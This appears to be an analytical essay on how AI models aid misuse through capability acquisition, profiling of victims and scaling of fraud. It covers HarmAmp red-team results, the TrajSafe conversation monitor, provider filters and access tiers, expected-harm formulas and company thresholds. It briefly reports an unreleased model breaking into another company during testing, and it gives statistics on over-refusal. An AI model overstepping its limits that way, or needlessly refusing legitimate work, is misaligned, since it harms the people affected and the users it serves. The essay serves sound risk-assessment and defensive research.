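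The simulated users may have an advantage over real beginners because they have a plan and always know what to ask next, which one of Tang and colleagues' participants found hardest. But real criminals can be more persistent and inventive than a model following a plan. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't capture the variety of real attackers, and they propose pairing people of different skill levels with assistants. Such a study could measure both cooperation and uplift if it included a control group.

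There are no separate scores for capability acquisition, targeted profiling and operational scaling. If the 132 test scenarios have the same mix as the full benchmark, about 84 involve acquisition, 30 profiling and 17 scaling. With only 17 conversations, a harm score near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of more than 20 points in either direction, so a reliable comparison of the three categories would need more scenarios.

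A breakdown would also help check the classifier. A profile of the retired man or the fiftieth version of a message may contain only ordinary sentences, so a classifier that looks for dangerous content could miss both. A low score for profiling might then mean that WildGuard missed the harm, not that the assistant refused.

The results are weak evidence about the best assistants now available, because the three tested were small or dated from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists misuse better than its predecessor, including over longer interactions. Anthropic also tests whole conversations. Its policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. Each kind of harm has its own grading rules.

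Anthropic's newest set of these tests, on influence operations, is better suited than HarmAmp's general classifier to testing for help with profiling and scaling. Its 16 scenarios, each run ten times, include profiling dissidents and inventing networks of fictitious citizens. Many of the requests look like routine office work, such as sorting posts or editing text, and the graders count partial help as harmful. Across all its conversation tests, Anthropic found that the new model did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but worse on tracking and surveillance when it had no standing instructions. Anthropic wrote the tests and used its own model to play the user, so an outside replication would be valuable.

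### How each kind of help looks to a reviewer

A reviewer, whether a person or an automated filter, needs different information for each kind of help and will wrongly suspect different people in each case.

| Kind of help | What to examine | Where it shows | Who may look suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability acquisition | What the answer would enable someone to do | Often in one exchange | Students, researchers, security staff |
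| Targeted profiling | Whose data it is, whether they agreed, and the purpose | In the conversation and the material supplied | Journalists, biographers, worried relatives |
| Operational scaling | Volume, repetition and recipients | Across the account's history | Marketing firms, translators, charities |

Requests for knowledge are the easiest to judge by content. In Fable 5.1, one filter screens the model's internal activity during every conversation for signs of hacking, and a separate language model helps decide whether to block the conversations that the filter flags. Content can also roughly indicate who is asking. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. Anthropic accepts that this rule blocks some people with innocent reasons for examining a compiled program.

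For profiling, the content of the answer is a poor guide to whether the assistant has helped someone do harm. The woman with the retired man's posts might receive a short, sympathetic summary of his worries and the people he trusts. His daughter could ask for the same summary because she wants to support him after her mother's death. To tell these cases apart, a reviewer would need to know whose posts they are, whether he agreed and what the user plans to do next, and the conversation may not contain any of this.

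#### A parent and a teenager's phone

Guo and colleagues give a detailed example that shows how much consent matters. A simulated parent with little technical knowledge wants to read a 16-year-old son's text messages. The parent first asks for help installing hidden monitoring software, and the assistant refuses and offers open alternatives. The parent then asks about legitimate parental controls, which the assistant explains. When the parent again asks to intercept the texts secretly, the assistant refuses again. It then helps with the last two requests, about how to discuss online safety with the son and which monitoring apps work openly with his consent.

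The parent wants to be able to monitor a child's messages in both refused requests and some of the answered ones. The same capability can therefore be legitimate or not, depending largely on whether the son knows. This case is mainly capability acquisition under the three questions about what a user lacks, because the parent lacks technical skill. So consent can matter even when the assistant isn't compiling a profile.

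In this conversation, the assistant refused when instructed to by a separate monitoring program that the researchers had trained. The researchers say the example shows that the program tracks intent instead of keywords. That may be true, but one example they chose themselves can't establish it. The second request is also less clear than they suggest, because the parent asks for an approved tool without saying that the son will be told, one message after asking for secrecy. A careful human reviewer might have asked about this before helping.

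#### Patterns across an account

Operational scaling may not be visible in any single reply. The swindler's 300 message variants for strangers in one afternoon look unusual together, though any one of them looks like an ordinary translation. The Kenyan operator's repeated requests for exactly 50 tweets would stand out in an account's history, but not in one tweet. HarmAmp covers only single conversations, so it can't test whether a provider would notice a pattern across many.

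A provider has to keep records to find such patterns. According to iTnews, Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms. Paying customers could opt out of retention with earlier models. Fable 5 also has a filter for large-scale attempts to copy its abilities into competing models. The filter targets copying rather than fraud, but it also depends on evidence that no single request contains. The drawback of keeping records is that the company stores the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

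An assistant's answer can also depend on whether the user's account is under suspicion. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. This makes sense if the flags are accurate, but a wrongly flagged security researcher could lose help with many legitimate tasks.

### The cost of refusing the wrong people

An assistant that refused every request would get a perfect harm score but help no one, so HarmAmp also includes 446 benign scenarios. The final test used 146 of them, drawn from a collection of harmless requests that look risky. Over-refusal is the share of these conversations in which the assistant needlessly refuses. Without extra safeguards, it was 8.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 12.3 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 21.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B. These rates are far higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers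 chose difficult cases.

Guo and colleagues built their monitoring program, TrajSafe, to reduce harm without causing many more refusals. It is a small language model that reads the conversation before each reply. It can stay silent, or it can tell the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, answer in more general terms, steer the conversation towards a safer aim, or refuse. Its training rewarded it for preventing harmful replies and for intervening rarely.

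| Assistant | Harm score alone | Harm score with TrajSafe | Over-refusal alone | Over-refusal with TrajSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.36% | 9.85% | 8.90% | 11.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.42% | 0.76% | 21.23% | 21.92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.39% | 0.76% | 12.33% | 15.07% |

The best competing filter cut Llama's harm score only to 29.55 per cent and raised over-refusal to 55.48 per cent. TrajSafe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on other scenarios from the same benchmark. On the scenarios built from AgentHarm, which were not in its training data, TrajSafe still had a lower harm score than that filter (15.38 per cent against 32.69 per cent), but its relative lead was smaller.

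Small differences in over-refusal matter because most users are honest. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is malicious and the other 999 are as sensitive as HarmAmp's benign scenarios. For Llama, TrajSafe would prevent about 0.77 harmful conversations per 1,000 and cause about 27 extra refusals, or roughly 36 for each harmful conversation prevented. The competing filter would cause about 820 extra refusals. Most real conversations look much less risky than these scenarios, so there should be fewer extra refusals in practice, but the comparison shows why developers can't choose a safeguard by its harm score alone.

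Refusal rates can also leave out harmless requests that a product's filters stop. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused none of its benign test requests through the programming interface and 0.34 per cent in the chat product, but it ran those tests without the production filters. At the June launch, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's filters triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. The company says that Fable 5.1's filters make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

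In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi found the range of biology questions that triggered the filters "sometimes comically" broad, but defended the release. He argued that the realistic alternative to losing Fable 5 in 5 per cent of cases was not having it at all. This is a fair point about how the filters affect customers, particularly since a flagged user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. It is less reassuring for a biologist whose work mostly involves questions that trigger the filters.

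### Different access for different users

Developers can reduce this problem by giving trusted users fewer restrictions. Anthropic relaxes some biology safeguards for people it has vetted through a life sciences programme, and it planned in September to do the same for cybersecurity. It also offers business customers Claude Security, a product that uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest fixes for a person to review. These customers benefit from the stronger model but can't use it for whatever they like.

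OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench without its production safeguards. Most customers can't use Astra without those safeguards. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the broadly released version can review code and repair flaws, but refuses more advanced requests such as writing a demonstration attack.

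An assessor should record the date and the type of access along with the name of the model, because access differs between users and changes quickly. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI said that a group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity functions first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak programme. In August, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reported that Daybreak has two tiers and that only the higher one included the more advanced model then on offer. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a separate model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed twelve days later.

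Access tiers also make vetting part of the safeguard. The results without safeguards apply to anyone the developer approves by mistake, and testing only the public version would miss this risk. An assessor should therefore ask how the developer checks applicants and what it monitors after approving them.

These tiers mainly limit capability acquisition in fields such as hacking and biology. The woman with the retired man's posts needs an assistant that reads well, and the swindler with one working message needs one that writes well. The public version does both. Whether it helps them depends on its training to refuse and on the provider's review of accounts. OpenAI says Astra handles fraud requests more safely than its predecessor and also does better when the danger comes from context rather than an explicit request. Its safety overview gives no separate figures for profiling or scaling,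 so outside testers would have to measure these themselves, for example by asking the public version to profile consenting volunteers and varying the stated purpose.

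## Turning each kind of help into a risk estimate

Tests can show that an assistant helps a swindler write to 300 strangers, but not how much money the strangers will lose. That also depends on how many other people use it the same way, how often they try and how much each victim has. An assessor can combine these quantities in a formula for the expected harm in a year:

expected harm = A × N × p × h

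Here A is the number of actors, N is the number of attempts each makes per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success.

The three kinds of help mostly change different terms. Capability acquisition raises A, because people who couldn't attempt the fraud before can now try it. It also raises p for beginners who would have tried anyway. Targeted profiling raises p and sometimes h, for example when it shows an extortionist how much a victim can pay. Operational scaling raises N and often lowers p a little, because the attacker takes less care over each attempt.

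### A worked example

Suppose 100 swindlers each make 10 attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. Together they make 1,000 attempts a year, and their 20 victims lose $100,000 in total. The table shows how this total changes with each kind of help.

| Situation | Actors | Attempts per actor | Success rate | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
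| No assistant | 100 | 10 | 2% | $100,000 |
| Acquisition: 200 beginners join | 100 and 200 | 10 | 2% and 1% | $200,000 |
| Profiling | 100 | 10 | 5% | $250,000 |
| Scaling | 100 | 100 | 1.5% | $750,000 |
| Profiling and scaling | 100 | 100 | 5% | $2,500,000 |

The beginners succeed half as often as the experienced swindlers, but there are twice as many of them, so total losses double. The success rate across all 3,000 attempts falls from 2 to about 1.3 per cent. A bank that tracked only this rate would conclude that fraud was becoming less effective. The assessor should therefore calculate the harm for each group separately and add the results.

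Profiling alone adds $150,000 and scaling alone adds $650,000, but together they add $2.4 million, three times the sum, because the terms multiply. This assumes the swindlers can still profile every target well at the higher volume. If scaling still cut the success rate by a quarter, as it does in the row for scaling alone, the rate would be 3.75 per cent and the total about $1.9 million. Profiling could also increase the harm per success. If it let the swindlers take $8,000 from each victim instead of $5,000, the total for profiling alone would rise from $250,000 to $400,000.

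The ranking in the table depends on the numbers chosen. If the assistant brought in 2,000 beginners instead of 200, acquisition would raise the total to $1.1 million, more than scaling alone would. The formula also leaves out limits on volume, such as warier victims and a shortage of money mules, so the real increase from scaling could be much smaller than calculated.

Safeguards reduce only the harm that the assistant adds. If it helps 14 per cent of the swindlers who want to scale up, it adds about $91,000 instead of $650,000, and the original $100,000 remains. This assumes that the other swindlers carry on as before. Some will probably try again or switch to another assistant, so the relevant share is those who eventually get help, not just those who get it the first time they ask.

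### Rare but very large harms

An average summarizes the harm from fraud reasonably well because fraud has many victims every year, but it is poorly suited to extremely rare attacks that could kill many people.

Suppose 1,000 people could carry out an attack that would kill a million, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, although nearly every year passes without an attack. If an assistant makes 2,000 more people able to do it, and they are just as likely to act, the expected harm rises to 3,000 deaths a year. In the fraud example, 2,000 new beginners added $1 million in losses. A small rise in the number of people capable of a mass-casualty attack can therefore account for most of a risk estimate that includes such attacks, even if the assistant helps far more people with fraud.

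Capability acquisition matters most in this case because it can increase both the number of people able to carry out an attack and their chance of success. The other terms have less room to grow. An attacker of this kind will probably make only one attempt, so help with repeating it adds little. Each success is already catastrophic, and the attacker usually doesn't need to understand a particular victim, so targeted profiling also adds little.

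Past deaths can't confirm such an estimate, because the chance of a decade without an attack is about 99 per cent with 1,000 able people and still about 97 per cent with 3,000. The estimate also depends heavily on how many able people would want to attack, which nobody can measure well. If the chance per person were one in a billion, the assistant would add 2 expected deaths a year instead of 2,000.

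For harms like this, an assessor should report both the average loss and the chance that losses exceed a stated level. In the example, the chance of a million deaths in a year rises from about 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. A government might accept a steady loss of 1,000 lives a year from a useful activity but refuse a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing a million at once, even though the averages are the same.

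### Models of nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) applies the four-term formula to nine kinds of cyberattack. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to states spying on governments. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. The paper expresses all harm in dollars per year, which makes the scenarios comparable but leaves out deaths and distress.

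The researchers divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, from choosing a target to causing damage. They multiply the steps' probabilities of success, because an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. If four steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time and a fifth succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds about 6.6 per cent of the time. An assistant that raises the weakest step to 30 per cent triples the overall rate, but one that makes a strong step certain raises it by only a ninth. The same assistant can therefore help one attacker a great deal but barely help another who struggles with a different step.

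The baseline describes attackers who get no meaningful help from AI. The researchers built it mostly from data covering the previous two or three years, and an outside expert reviewed each model. No trials had measured how AI would change the models' terms, so the researchers asked estimators to imagine an AI system that could solve a particular test problem and to say what the number of attackers, the success rate and the other terms would then be. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

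Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each made 50 estimates, then the group discussed them and did a second round. Because this took so much work, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the terms for the other eight scenarios, playing five different experts. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its estimates with the human experts'. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimators' ranges and multiplied them, to show how much the uncertainty in each term affected the total.

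#### What the models found

Expected harm with the best AI of autumn 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was considerably higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every problem in both test sets. The 2025 AI increased expected harm most in phishing by amateurs. The estimators explained that models could already collect information about people and write personalized emails, which combines profiling and scaling.

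That result is plausible, but the tests are a weak basis for it. Neither set of problems tests whether a model can deceive people, a gap Murray and colleagues list among their limitations. A model could get much better at hacking puzzles without becoming any more persuasive, or the reverse. The phishing estimate therefore reflects Claude's prior assumptions about AI and fraud more than the scores.

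Expected harm fell below the baseline for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The estimators thought that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall was probably an error in the method, because Claude often gave narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even when it predicted almost no change. The espionage result also fits poorly with a campaign Anthropic had described a month earlier, in which a state-sponsored group used Claude for most of the work. That campaign suggests the group found the model useful, though one campaign can't show that espionage causes more harm overall.

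None of the four terms accounted for most of the change across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, although it had the greatest effect in the worked example above. Claude reasoned that more attempts increase the risk of arrest and that attackers often lack the infrastructure to make them. These limits on scaling are sensible, but nobody tested whether they hold for attackers who use current models.

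The researchers also report three kinds of uplift. "Efficacy uplift" is the ratio of success rates with and without AI. "Volume uplift" is the same ratio for total attacks, which include both attacks by new attackers and additional attempts by existing ones. An assessor would have to count these two groups separately to distinguish acquisition from scaling. "Target uplift" means that attackers can move to larger or better-defended victims. The researchers found no clear sign of target uplift in their modeling of ransomware. For infrastructure, the number of attackers rose more at large facilities than at small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

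#### How uncertain they are

The ransomware scenario shows how much the risk estimate depends on who makes it. Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times Claude's. The other eight scenarios have no human estimates to check against, and if Claude's estimates were similarly low there, the results are much too low.

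The experts weren't always reliable either. One estimated the risk with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate however difficult the test problem was. The average of the experts' results lay above the middle half of those results, so a minority of very large values determined it.

Damage from cyberattacks is probably just as uneven. If 99 attacks cost $10,000 each and one costs $10 million, the average is about $110,000, and the largest attack accounts for 91 per cent of the losses. An expert who pictures a typical attack will miss most of the harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such extremes are hard to estimate by intuition and recommend modelling them separately. They add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of losses exceeding a given amount rather than the average loss.

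The models also leave out new defences and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. The researchers therefore call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two people who argue about whether AI makes ransomware "much worse" can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the success rate or the size of the ransom, then look for evidence on that point.

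### What existing thresholds cover

Most AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Each threshold describes something a model must not be able to do unless those safeguards are in place. Companies rarely base this decision on expected harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in an undated report on cyber risk that a threshold based on risk would be more direct but is hard to apply reliably because future risk is so uncertain. Murray and colleagues ran into difficulties that support this view.

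According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' cyber thresholds usually concern either significant help for people with little expertise or AI that can carry out a whole attack alone. The help for non-experts is capability acquisition. Full automation supplies labour as well as knowledge, so it covers some operational scaling. But the wording differs between companies, and the differences matter:

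- Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person who could use the model to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It compares the model with other publicly available research and tools.
- Anthropic's covers models that can significantly "enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks.
- Microsoft has four levels, most of which depend on how much the model helps low-skilled attackers. Its medium level includes partly automated phishing and "generic target identification".
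- Meta includes widespread economic damage through "scaled long form fraud and scams".
- OpenAI's "High" level includes models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

Operational scaling therefore does have thresholds, but mainly for hacking. Meta's threshold is the only one on this list that clearly covers the swindler with one working message, and only if he is part of a very large wave of fraud. No company on the list has a separate threshold for profiling. Microsoft's wording comes closest, but it covers identifying a generic target, which is nearly the opposite of studying one retired man.

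Another entry in the Frontier Model Forum's table refers to uplift that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale". This could in principle cover any of the three kinds of help, as long as the attack is a cyberattack. But a company that used it would have to estimate the terms of the formula, or at least explain how it judged the harm without them.

The Frontier Model Forum also notes that nobody has agreed on how much help is "significant". It leaves open whether to add up small gains across many beginners or look for one person who could do great damage. In the formula, the first approach focuses on A and the second on p and h. A company that looks only for one dangerous user could miss an assistant that makes 100,000 people slightly better at fraud.

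#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

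The level describes the model and doesn't account for how many people can use it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. At its launch in November, only selected, vetted customers could use it. A weaker model that anyone can download could add more expected harm, because far more attackers would have it. The Critical rating still helps the company estimate how much damage a stolen copy or a badly vetted customer could do.

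Most fraud falls outside OpenAI's risk framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions for a danger to count: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Ordinary fraud is plausible and measurable, but it is not novel, and its losses build up over many cases. OpenAI also handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules for its models, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Without a threshold for these abilities, a rise in a model's ability to profile or persuade people won't trigger the framework's duties, though the company may still have other protections against this kind of harm.

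The threshold for severe harm is also very high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version from 2023, defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the death or severe harm of many people. Reported losses to internet crime in the United States were about $21 billion in 2025. An assistant that doubled them would add only about a tenth of $200 billion. Actual losses are higher because many victims don't report them, but even a very large increase in fraud could fall short of this definition.

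OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems being built. The rewrite followed Astra's cyber results and an incident in which an unreleased model broke into another company during testing. Neither concerns fraud or profiling, so on their own they give little reason to expect new thresholds in those areas.

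Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has one level for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and another for novel ones, CB-2. Both concern what the model helps someone make, so they measure capability acquisition. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the model still fell short of CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* is concerned with a similar range of users, from people with minimal expertise who might recreate known threats to highly skilled people who might build weapons.

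#### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The description of cyberattacks mentions scaling, and the description of manipulation mentions personalised targeting. The code therefore covers all three kinds of help more clearly than most company thresholds do.

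But the code's definition of manipulation concerns large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so defrauding one retired man would not qualify. The code also lets companies define their own acceptable levels of risk, so whether profiling is really limited in Europe depends largely on each company's own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the code, and OpenAI continues to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it for the most serious risks.

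#### A threshold for weapons of mass destruction

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tried to make the usual thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons measurable. They specify the user, the attack and the comparison. In biology, for example, the user must have passed at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field. The attack must aim at 100 or more casualties, and the uplift must be "material" compared with public tools such as a search engine. They call an uplift material if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, so a trivial gain wouldn't cross the threshold even if a huge study detected it.

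Participants wrote attack plans in three groups. One group worked without the model, another had it from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated the model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

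The study's design is better suited to measuring help with a new plan than help with an old one. The group without the model didn't return on the second day, so the researchers couldn't measure how much people improve just by revising their work. Some of the third group's gain may come from the extra time. A fourth group that revised its plans with only a search engine would let the researchers measure that effect.

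The framework covers only capability acquisition, which is reasonable for weapons that could kill many people. But it deliberately leaves out both complete beginners and people with more training, so Gupta and colleagues might find no material uplift from a model that gives trained scientists the one thing they lack. A result from this framework helps estimate p in the formula for one group of actors, but the assessor still has to find A and the values for every other group.

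| Threshold | Acquisition | Profiling | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, cyber | Yes | No | Partly, through automated attacks |
| Anthropic, cyber | Yes | No | Partly, through automated attacks |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | Yes | No | No |
| Meta, cyber | Indirectly | Only as part of fraud | Yes, including fraud |
| Microsoft, cyber | Yes | Generic targets only | Partly, through automated tasks |
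| OpenAI, cyber | Indirectly | No | Yes, for hacking |
| EU code of practice | Yes | As part of manipulation | Yes, for cyberattacks |
| Gupta and colleagues, CBRN | Yes, for one group of users | No | No |

A company could add thresholds for profiling and scaling without estimating the total harm. For profiling, it could limit how much cheaper the model is than an investigator at producing accurate profiles of strangers. For scaling, it could limit the number of usable fraudulent attempts the model makes possible per hour of human work. Both limits would be somewhat arbitrary, as is a floor of 100 casualties.

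### Whether capability tests measure risk

Company thresholds depend mostly on tests of what a model can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that such tests cover only a small part of risk. A test can show that a model is able to do a harmful task, but estimating the harm also requires knowing whether attackers would use the model and how much damage would follow. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that attackers adopt a tool if it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, is easy to use or helps them avoid detection. They argue that the damage depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new attacks possible, and how many more people it enables to attack.

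Their main example is phishing. Researchers had repeatedly shown that language models write good phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's count of phishing fell suddenly when a service that gave away free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what had limited attackers. They also mention Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible reply. If so, testing whether a model's emails are convincing measures a quality these scammers don't want.

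Both points are good reasons not to equate a test score with risk, but weaker evidence about the risk itself. A count of phishing reports mostly reflects the number of attempts, so it could miss an increase in the success rate or in the loss per victim. The scammers Herley describes filter out sceptical people because conversations take up their time. If a model handles the conversations cheaply, the scammers have less reason to filter.

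Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 small technical questions that a hacker might ask, worded so that they didn't sound malicious. The models answered at least 90 per cent of them, but only 33 to 55 per cent of the answers were correct. The researchers judged the risk from this use to be moderate, because it saved attackers some time but still required technical knowledge and didn't let them attack many more targets. They didn't measure what any user gained. Their rating covers assistants that answer questions, not the agents that have since carried out much of the work in real attacks.

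The best reply to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, which they discuss themselves, is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. Attackers may ignore a capability for years and then adopt it when prices fall or someone builds an easier tool. Broad testing gives an early warning, while crime statistics show the problem only after people have lost money. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but answer that researchers have limited time and must still decide which dangers to study first. They cite the thousands of papers on images altered to fool computer vision, a technique for which they found no documented case of criminals using it to cause harm.

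Events since then somewhat favour the reply. Within months of their paper, Anthropic reported the AI-written ransomware and the extortion of 17 organisations, and more cases followed. Capability tests had given some warning that models could do such work, but no warning of which criminals would use them or how much they would steal. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 post from a Washington research institute, suggests a practical middle course in which evaluators name the actor and the resources he already has, identify which obstacle the model removes, and record which remain.

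The December 2025 risk models, which Swanda co-authored, take a similar approach with numbers. Murray and colleagues treat a test score as evidence about the terms of the formula and allow for obstacles the test doesn't cover. They justify using scores by arguing that researchers can't run a realistic trial with state hackers, and that human trials can't measure language models that don't exist yet. Their estimates could still be wrong about how attackers behave, but they are specific enough to check. As language models reach the scores in the ransomware scenario, researchers could compare the predicted losses with insurance claims from small companies. If the number of attacks rises but their success rate doesn't, for example, the experts may have judged adoption correctly and underestimated the defenders.
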